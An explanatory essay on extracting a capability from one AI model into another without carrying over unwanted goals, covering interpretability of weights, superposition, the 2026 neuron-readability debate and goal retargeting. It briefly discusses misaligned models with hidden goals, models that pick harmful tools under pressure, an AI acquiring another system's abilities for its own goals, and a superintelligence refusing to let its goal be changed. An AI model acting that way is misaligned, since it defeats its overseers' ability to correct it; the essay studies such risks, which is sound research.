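# Hard-to-read weights and the transfer of capabilities between AI models

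## What it takes to move a capability from one model to another

Capability transfer means trying to give one AI model an ability that another trained model already has, such as translating legal documents or finding flaws in software. Modern models store their skills and tendencies together in a large set of numbers, called weights, which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads source code. Transferring a skill may therefore also transfer something unwanted, such as a habit of deceiving users or, more worryingly, a goal that the developers never intended. How likely this is depends on the methods used to extract the skill from the first model, the donor, and add it to the second, the recipient.

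### Weights, activations and training

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's units, called neurons after the cells in the brain, are arranged in layers, and each layer passes numbers to the next. In an image model, the first layers may detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines weights as the numbers that represent the strength of the connections between neurons.

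A neuron with two inputs might have the weights 0.5 and −1. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the neuron computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2. If it follows the common rule of turning negative results into zero, it passes on 0. If the inputs are 4 and 1, it passes on 1. The weights are the same in both cases, but the neuron's activation, the temporary value it computes while the network processes one particular input, is different. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions or trillions of weights.

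Developers choose the layout of the network, and training sets the weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes this process for a language model. The weights start as random numbers. The network receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, then a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network can write fluent prose.

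This long first stage is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and the training process rewards or penalises it, so the model doesn't need worked answers to copy. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check of whether a sum is correct or a program runs.

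All these stages usually adjust the same weights. If a company trains a model to solve harder equations and then trains it to be polite, one set of weights holds the results of both. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that current practice entangles the training that makes models well-behaved with the training that limits what they can do, so deeply that developers struggle to tell which one caused a given loss of performance.

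Nobody writes a trained network the way a programmer writes the tipping feature in a food delivery app. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei says AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. The methods these systems learn can be odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity down into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

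### Capability, disposition and goal

A chess program may be able to beat strong club players and also, if its user asks, play badly enough for a child to win. Finding strong moves and losing on purpose are both capabilities, meaning things the program can do when someone sets it to the task. It can still find strong moves during games it loses on purpose. Unless asked to lose, the program plays to win, which is a disposition, meaning something it tends to do across many situations.

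A goal is a stronger notion than a disposition. A system with a goal pursues the same outcome by different means as circumstances change. If the opponent shuts down a chess program's attack on the king, for example, the program switches to the other side of the board or trades pieces into an ending it can win. A program that always opened by pushing its king's pawn would have a disposition but no goal behind that habit, because without the pawn it would not look for another way to do what that move did.

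When asked to lose, the same program uses the same knowledge of chess to steer towards a loss. Its behaviour shows that its goal can easily change while its skill stays the same. This doesn't establish that skill and goal are separate inside the network, where a single mechanism for judging positions might serve both playing to win and playing to lose.

A goal in this sense also doesn't require a feeling of wanting, or a place in the network where the goal is written. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) studies models that stay competent in a new setting but pursue something their designers did not intend, and it explicitly omits both requirements. Under its definition, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. This definition describes the model from the outside, so it leaves open whether the model has a separate part for the goal that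 an engineer could leave behind when transferring the capabilities.

Researchers often call dispositions "propensities", and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast with capabilities a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in educational testing. A system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it climbs. More ability never lowers the score. With a disposition, too much can do as much harm as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

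P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, l and u are the lower and upper limits that the task tolerates, and A is a scaling factor that sets the curve's peak to 1. For example, suppose a model biased toward red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest bias leads it to the wrong answer, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

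Another way to isolate a disposition is to test it where skill cannot decide the outcome. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. They told the models that both tools achieved the same end and warned them not to use the harmful one. They then added pressure, such as a deadline, while the safe tool kept returning errors. A model's choice of tool therefore reflected its disposition much more than its ability. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocuous names but kept the warnings, the measured propensity of OpenAI's o4-mini to use them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Tests for inherited dispositions in a recipient model have to account for swings this large between test settings.

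The distinction also appears in regulation. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as its capabilities.

Goals are harder to measure, and existing work covers only part of the concept. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and finds that most of the models tested are not fully goal-directed. But the experimenter supplies the goal in these tests, while the worry about transfer is about goals that a model carries in its weights from one task to the next, whatever its instructions.

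Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which matters for any claim that someone has taken a capability out of a model. A suppressed capability is still in the weights, and a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it back. The chess program's skill is only suppressed when it loses on request. Much the same may be true of a model's knowledge of explosives when it refuses to answer questions about them.

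### Three routes out of a donor

The most ambitious route is to read the skill out of the weights. An investigator would break the network into parts, work out what each part does and test those descriptions, following the reverse-engineering steps that Sharkey and colleagues lay out. Once the investigator understood the method, they could write it as ordinary software or teach it to people. The donor's goals would not carry over, because the investigator would write down only what they had understood. Researchers have reverse engineered the small clock-arithmetic network, but Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field still had a long way to go with large models.

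It is also possible to move the numbers without understanding them. This is a transplant, and it takes several forms. An engineer can copy a block of weights from donor to recipient. Or the engineer can subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and add the difference, known as a task vector, to another model:

new recipient = old recipient + (donor after fine-tuning − donor before)

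A third form copies a direction, a pattern across many activations that represents a concept or tendency, and adds it to the recipient's activations while the recipient runs. All of these forms depend on a given position meaning the same thing in both networks. Two networks that began from different random numbers may both have a neuron that responds to wheels, but at position 12 in one and position 3,050 in the other. A direct copy then puts numbers in positions where they mean nothing. Transplants are therefore easiest between models that developers trained from the same initial or pretrained weights.

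The remaining route is distillation, in which developers train a recipient, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a donor, the "teacher". They don't need access to the teacher's weights, so the method works even on models that a company offers only through a website. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because someone must first train the teacher. Whether the student also acquires the teacher's dispositions is an empirical question.

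### Who would want this

Developing a leading AI system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a company found that its best model was misaligned, meaning that the model had goals or dispositions the developers did not intend and would reject, it would have strong reasons to keep the model's skills. It might try to move them into a weaker model with a better record.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that if a network predicts the structure of proteins better than any tool people have designed, it probably represents something about proteins that nobody knows yet. Biologists would want that knowledge but have no use for the rest of the network. For them, a working copy of the capability in another model is a poor substitute for an explanation, so the natural approach is to read the knowledge from the network's weights.

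The last case is hypothetical. An AI system with its own goals might want an ability that another system has, such as chip design. Like the developer, it would risk transferring the donor's goals along with the ability, and this could change the goals it wanted the ability for. This obstacle would be less serious if an AI system could read another network's weights better than people can.

### The argument that unreadable weights block clean extraction

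The case for pessimism about transplants runs as follows.

1. The donor's capability lies in its weights.
2. Nobody can tell from the weights which parts serve the skill and which serve the goal.
3. In trained networks the skill and the goal share parts.
4. So a transplant either brings the donor's dispositions along or damages the skill.
5. So clean extraction needs better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), or a route that avoids the weights.

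Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about what people know. Even if skill and goal were in entirely separate parts of a network, an engineer who could not find the boundary would be unable to separate them. Premise 3 is about the network itself, and it could be true even if engineers knew what every part did. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of ability can in principle go with almost any goal, does not rule out premise 3, because a particular network may still use the same parts for both.

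Premise 1 would weaken if much of a model's ability came from the way developers set it up. Developers give models scaffolding, which is software that lets them plan, keep notes and use a web browser, and they let models compute for longer before answering. An engineer can test how much this contributes by giving the same software and computing time to a different model. The premise stands if the second model performs worse than the original. If it performs as well, the ability came largely from the scaffolding, which people wrote and can copy without working with the weights.

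A single good demonstration could overturn premise 2. Investigators would receive a model's weights, identify which parts serve a skill and which serve a goal, and predict what disabling each would do. They would have to do this before running the test, because it is easy to invent an explanation for any set of parts afterward. One reason to expect difficulty is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

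Researchers can test premise 3 by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it was needed for. If they could remove a disposition without damaging the skill, and in another copy remove the skill without damaging the disposition, the two would not depend on the same parts. The answer will probably be a matter of degree and may vary with how developers trained the network. Researchers also have to test the ablated network on a wide range of tasks, or they may miss damage to the skill.

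Premise 4 does not strictly follow from the earlier premises. An engineer who cannot read weights could still make a thousand transplants, test them all and keep the best, or could transplant first and train the unwanted disposition away afterwards. The premise also assumes that such trial and error fails, either because every transplant keeps some unwanted disposition or because testing cannot identify the ones that don't. Evidence against the premise would be a recipient that has the donor's full skill and shows none of the donor's dispositions, even under the kind of pressure that Sehwag and colleagues applied.

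The conclusion in premise 5 fails if trial and error works, because extraction would then need neither interpretability nor a method that bypasses the weights. It is also vulnerable if student models pick up their teachers' dispositions along with the skills, because distillation would then not transfer the skills alone, and extraction would depend more on interpretability.

The argument so far is about goals, but most experiments measure dispositions such as refusal or flattery. If refusal could be cleanly separated from skill, that would refute the argument for the case of refusal. It would be much weaker evidence about a goal that a model pursues by different means in different contexts, because removing one of those means might not affect the others.

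## Why trained weights are hard to read

People who call a trained network uninterpretable may mean any of four things:

- Nobody has yet built a tool that turns the weights into an explanation.
- Several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.
- Finding the right explanation would take more computation than anyone could afford.
- No short explanation exists, because what the network learned is itself long and irregular.

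These claims have different consequences for someone who wants a donor model's skill without its goals. If the obstacle is a lack of tools, it may be temporary. If several explanations fit the weights, one might separate the skill from the goals where another does not, and better tools would not settle which to believe. If finding an explanation takes too much computation, an AI investigator would be stopped as well as a human one. If no short explanation exists, even a perfect tool would produce one too long to use.

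### Reordering a layer

Trained weights are hard to read partly because neurons have no labels. A programmer can look up a function in source code by its name, but a neuron has only a position in its layer. That position is arbitrary, because an engineer can reorder the neurons in a layer, keeping each one's connections, without changing what the network computes.

Suppose a small network has two neurons that receive the inputs and one output that combines their results. Neuron A has the weights 0.5 and −1, neuron B has the weights 1 and 1, and the output multiplies A's activation by 3 and B's by 2. For the inputs 4 and 1, A's activation is 1 and B's is 5, so the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 13. Swapping the positions of A and B, along with the output's two weights, gives a network whose output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13. The two networks also give the same output for every other input, because the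 order of addition doesn't change the sum.

In general, a layer and the weights that read from it compute

y = V · ReLU(W x)

where x is the list of inputs, W holds the weights into the layer, V holds the weights out of it, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. A reordering P shuffles the rows of W, and the reverse shuffle Pᵀ, applied to V, undoes it:

V Pᵀ · ReLU(P W x) = V · ReLU(W x)

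Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output, because ReLU treats each number separately and the shuffle can come before or after it. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same behaviour. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same.

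Shuffling the neurons makes a single network little harder to read, because each neuron keeps its connections, and those determine its role. But nobody can write an index for all networks in which neuron 12 always handles grammar.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early work on image models suggested that a reader couldn't simply label neurons one by one and then study how they connect, because some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

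The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents concepts as overlapping directions in its limited number of dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) set out the mathematics. Superposition lets a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons. With one concept per neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and a model that can write about almost anything needs far more.

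Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for one concept. Their coordinates are roughly

a = (1, 0)
b = (−0.5, 0.87)
c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding the arrows of the concepts present. The next layer reads a concept back by multiplying the stored point by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two products. Reading an arrow against itself gives 1, and reading it against either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

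If only the first concept is present, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the stored point is a. The three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The negative numbers are interference from the overlap, and ReLU turns them into zeros, which leaves the original input, (1, 0, 0). If the first two concepts are present, the input is (1, 1, 0) and the stored point is a + b. The readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output contains the right concepts at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the layer gives the same output as it would for an empty input.

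The scheme therefore suits concepts that are rarely present. If each of the three appears 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, compared with more than half if each appears half the time. Two concepts present together can also be mistaken for a third. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes five concepts represented by two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple".

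Studying the three-arrow layer neuron by neuron would be confusing because neither neuron has a single meaning. The first neuron's activation is the first coordinate, which is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for both of the others. The second neuron's activation is zero for the first concept and takes opposite values for the other two.

The same layer also shows how superposition could cause the removal of one concept to damage another. Suppose an engineer tries to delete the first concept by setting the first coordinate to zero. The layer now stores the second concept as (0, 0.87), which reads back as 0.75 instead of 1, even though the two concepts are unrelated. If the first concept were an unwanted disposition and the second were part of a skill, removing the disposition would damage the skill, as the pessimistic argument predicts.

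However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains. A layer with more concepts than neurons must use some neurons for more than one concept, but a layer with enough neurons can do this too. For example, a layer of two neurons can store just two concepts at right angles to each other, along the diagonals of a graph whose axes are the two neurons' activations. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere, and an engineer who knew their directions could remove either one without affecting the other.

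### Several explanations for one network

A network could compute whether exactly one of two switches is up by checking that at least one is up, but not both. It could also check whether the first is up and the second down, or the reverse. Both methods give the same output in all four cases, so an investigator has to look at the intermediate steps inside the network to tell which one it uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether looking inside a network reveals a single explanation of its behaviour. They used networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, so a better search could not have narrowed the results to one. In every case, more than one explanation passed their tests. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more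 than one interpretation. When the researchers instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed causal tests, in which researchers change a value inside the network and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. One algorithm could also match different sets of directions in the same network.

These networks are tiny, and the result may not carry over to large ones. A large network allows more rival explanations, but it also gives an investigator more to check each one against. The evidence from full-sized models is indirect. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model with sparse autoencoders (separate networks that split activations into more readable pieces) reported different results. Flaws in the tools could explain the difference. Méloux and colleagues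 point to a stricter standard that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which would presumably eliminate some of the rivals.

The ambiguity matters more for some purposes than others. A biologist who wants a network's knowledge of proteins can use any explanation that predicts proteins correctly. A developer who wants to certify that a group of neurons contains a skill and no goal needs more than correct predictions, because a rival explanation of the same neurons might include a goal.

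### The cost of the search

Even if only one circuit explained a skill, an investigator would have to find it. A network of 20 neurons contains about a million possible sets of neurons. A network of 300 neurons contains more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it is impossible to check them all.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether cleverer searches exist. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable for simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't make them easier. Some less ambitious searches are tractable.

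Proofs of this kind are about the worst case. They show that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every instance of the problem in a reasonable time as networks grow. They don't show that the networks people train are among the hard instances. Finding the shortest delivery route through a set of towns is also intractable in this sense, yet programs have found the best route through thousands of them because real maps have regularities that the hardest cases lack.

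Trained networks have regularities as well, so the result does not make reading them hopeless. But it means that people are very unlikely to build an efficient circuit finder that is guaranteed to work on every possible network, and an AI investigator would face the same limit. A developer who relies on circuit discovery has to show by experiment that it works on their network. Even after the search finds a circuit, which is a set of parts, somebody still has to work out what it does.

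### The case that neurons are readable after all

The claim about missing tools has changed the most in 2026. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and then score the explanations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, which means it accounted for most of what makes the neuron fire strongly.

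Nick Cammarata, who started that project and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence.

He now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

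The evidence for the wider argument about image models comes from retraining. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which seemed to be a clear case of superposition. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were occurring, neurons in the small versions should mix unrelated concepts because there are too few neurons to represent each concept separately. Instead, he found neurons with broader meanings, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars.

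Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns that build on earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary, but a reader can reconstruct how each pattern led to the next. Superposition, by contrast, groups concepts that rarely occur together, whatever they mean, so knowing one concept in a group barely helps a reader work out the others.

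Poor tools can also make a neuron look polysemantic. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on parts of web addresses written in Base64, a way of encoding data as text. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

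A neuron in a modern model can have one role when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Each end of this range is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He gives the 2023 figure for GPT-2 XL as 1.7%, by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds just one main meaning in about 70% of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons he sampled at random.

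Several other groups have reached compatible results. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders. A description is sparse when few units matter at a time, which makes circuits easier to trace.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, followed up his essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also removed a neuron and replaced it with activations guessed from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.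 These tests are more informative than finding a theme in a neuron's favourite examples, because a wrong description would fail them. The 95% figure is limited evidence, though, because random text is easy to tell apart from a neuron's subject, and passages that nearly match the description but don't make the neuron fire would be a harder test.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author is named John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts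 at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Replies to Cammarata

The numbers drew objections at once. A change of test can explain at least part of the rise from 1.7% to 70%, which is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a sample of 500 is about 4 percentage points. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose explanation by GPT-4 scored well enough, while the 2026 figure counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning when a researcher studies them with modern AI tools. A neuron with a single meaning that GPT-4 couldn't put into words would therefore fail the 2023 test but pass the newer one. Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B also means comparing different models, and a long review on the blog thezvi objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Measuring progress would require applying one test to the same neurons with both the old tools and the new.

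Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Some of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata partly agrees. He writes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one treats as one thing, and that readers should take them only as a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their narrower claim, that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, is easier to defend.

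Nanda worries that a person may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. This worry is more serious for the transfer of skills. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone could read correct labels for both neurons and still not find the plan. Explanations of neurons are also far from complete. If the sample of 500 is representative, about 92,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL do not have one main meaning.

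When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so a reader can apparently ignore most of the activity. But switching off these activations could seriously damage something the model does rarely while barely changing the average. For example, it could remove a goal that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances.

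Older evidence also suggests that labels on neurons leave things out. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an early image model, were less complete and harder to understand when based on single neurons than when based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute the result to an outdated architecture. The result may or may not hold for current language models.

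Even if neurons are readable, the rest of the network could still contain superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared set of values that every layer reads from and adds to. She argues that the need to save space is much greater there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the three-arrow example still describes the residual stream, and removing a direction from it could weaken an unrelated concept even if every neuron were correctly labeled.

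### From readable neurons to readable skills

Even if all these objections failed and every neuron received a short, correct label, the labels for GPT-2 XL would fill 7,680 pages at one label per line and 40 lines to a page. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. Its neurons also form about 47 billion pairs, and a pair can matter in ways that neither label suggests, as in Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks.

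The claim that no short explanation exists therefore looks weak for single neurons but much stronger for whole skills. In 2023 OpenAI warned that some neurons may behave in ways too complex to describe briefly, or may represent concepts that people have no words for. The later tests are evidence against this for most neurons. But if a skill consists of many thousands of special cases, each with its own neurons, an accurate account of it would be about as long as the list of cases. The review on thezvi describes Cammarata's picture as intelligence by brute force, in which each new concept gets another neuron. The small network that learned addition on a clock face shows that some skills have a short explanation, so the answer will vary from skill to skill.

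Knowledge of facts is an encouraging case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone studying the weights can therefore follow how the model recalls the fact, even though it isn't stored in a single place. This is more useful for writing the knowledge down than for removing it.

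Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on. He compares it to a crossword, where each answer constrains the ones around it, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. This would also reduce the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, since an explanation of one part would have to fit the explanations of neighbouring parts as well as that part's behaviour. He thinks the approach might provide most of what interpretability needs, but calls this highly speculative.

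Even if every neuron in a network were labelled, the labels might not distinguish the model's skills from its goals. For example, the chess program that can lose on request might have a neuron that detects an exposed king. That neuron could help the program attack the opponent's king when it plays to win, and leave its own king open when it plays to lose. The label would be accurate in both games, so a reader couldn't use it to tell whether the program is playing to win or lose. The reader would have to work that out from how the neuron's output combines with the rest of the network.

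Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found something similar in language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Fine-tuning produced the bad behaviour by reusing functions that neurons already had from pretraining. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning still helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. That method requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which a developer may not have if the unwanted goal arose during pretraining.

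## Whether a network's goal is a part that can be removed

A hand-written chess program usually has its goal in one place, a function that scores positions. Reversing the score makes the program play to lose, and the rest of the code can stay the same. If trained networks were laid out this way, a developer who found a donor's goal could replace it and keep the skill, without moving anything to another model. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this layout, though it can make the layout seem likely.

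### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in terms of final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and argues that almost any final goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. The standard illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence alone won't make a system kind. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from this that developers who want a system to have beneficial goals must design it to have them.

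The thesis is about which agents could exist, not how a particular agent stores its goal. Stuart Armstrong's essay *General purpose intelligence* defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, except goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. Bostrom also presents his thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, and notes that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choice might still be hard in practice.

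An agent in a long corridor of numbered cells shows the difference. The agent has one instruction for each cell: move left, move right or stay. Agent A moves right in every cell below +5, moves left in every cell above it, and stays at +5. Agent B follows the same pattern around −5. Both are perfectly competent, and anyone could write an equally competent agent for any other cell, so the orthogonality thesis holds in the corridor.

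But A has no separate part for its goal. To turn A into B, an engineer has to change the instructions for all 11 cells, −5 through +5. To send A to +6 instead, the engineer only has to change those for +5 and +6. Which instructions make up "the goal" therefore depends on the goal that will replace it.

The LessWrong post *orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between orthogonality in design, where developers could build a system for any goal they like, and orthogonality at runtime, where a finished system can switch to a different goal. The corridor agents are orthogonal in design but not at runtime, and a developer who already has a misaligned donor needs orthogonality at runtime.

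This distinction also weakens a recent critique of the paperclip scenario. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning in living things evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that a network keeps its skill and its goal in separate parts. It also supports pessimism about extraction, because a network that learned everything in pursuit of one goal may have learned mainly what that goal required. But it doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which could be true even if every possible agent mixed skill and goal, as the corridor agents do.

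### A destination or a set of habits

A trained network might have a general search procedure that takes a goal as its input, much as a satellite navigation system takes a destination. A driver can change the destination without changing the system's map or its procedure for finding routes.

A network might also work like a commuter who gets to the office purely by habit, turning left at the bakery and then going straight on to the station. None of these habits contains the office's address. With enough of them, including what to do when a road is closed or a train is late, the commuter would reach the office by different means in different circumstances. The commuter would then have a goal in the sense used here, even though the goal isn't written anywhere.

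If a donor works like the navigation system, an engineer can delete the destination and enter a new one. A donor that works like the commuter has a skill made up of habits, and removing the goal means removing those habits. Most networks are probably somewhere in between, for example doing a small amount of search that relies on many habits.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects the first minds that people build to be a mess by default, with no clearly separate goal that the rest of the system serves. He clarified this after some people misread his frequent claim that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. They took him to mean that any practical AI has a "goal slot" and that the challenge is to put the right goal in it. He thinks building an AI with anything close to a stable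 goal slot would itself require a mastery of how minds work. He expects that a superintelligence will eventually organize itself around a particular goal, but that by then it won't let anyone change that goal.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what people could do if they had excellent tools for reading networks. His answer is to "just retarget the search", which depends on two assumptions:

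1. The network has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends.
2. The network has developed a general-purpose search process, which takes in a target and returns a plan for reaching it.

If both are true, an engineer can find the concept, find the search process and connect the two. Wentworth proposes this as a way to align a model, but it would also help a developer whose best model is skilled but misaligned. The developer could change the model's target and keep the rest.

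The first assumption relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners who study the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. Wentworth guesses that networks are more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values". He also thinks engineers would probably have to build the target out of the network's own concepts, because no single existing concept would match it. A network also learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so a target could work well in familiar situations but turn out to be ambiguous once the model learned finer distinctions. Wentworth accepts that the plan isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He still included retargeting as a step in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023).

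Wentworth supports the second assumption by arguing that training favours compact solutions, and that one search routine for many problems takes up less of a network than a separate routine for each. Such a routine can also call itself to solve subproblems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. If the routine accepts new destinations for subproblems, it should also accept one from an engineer. The engineer would change only the outermost search, the one for the final goal.

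People seem to have something like this. Wentworth lists jobs a colleague had to do over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Nobody could have learned a separate habit for each one in advance.

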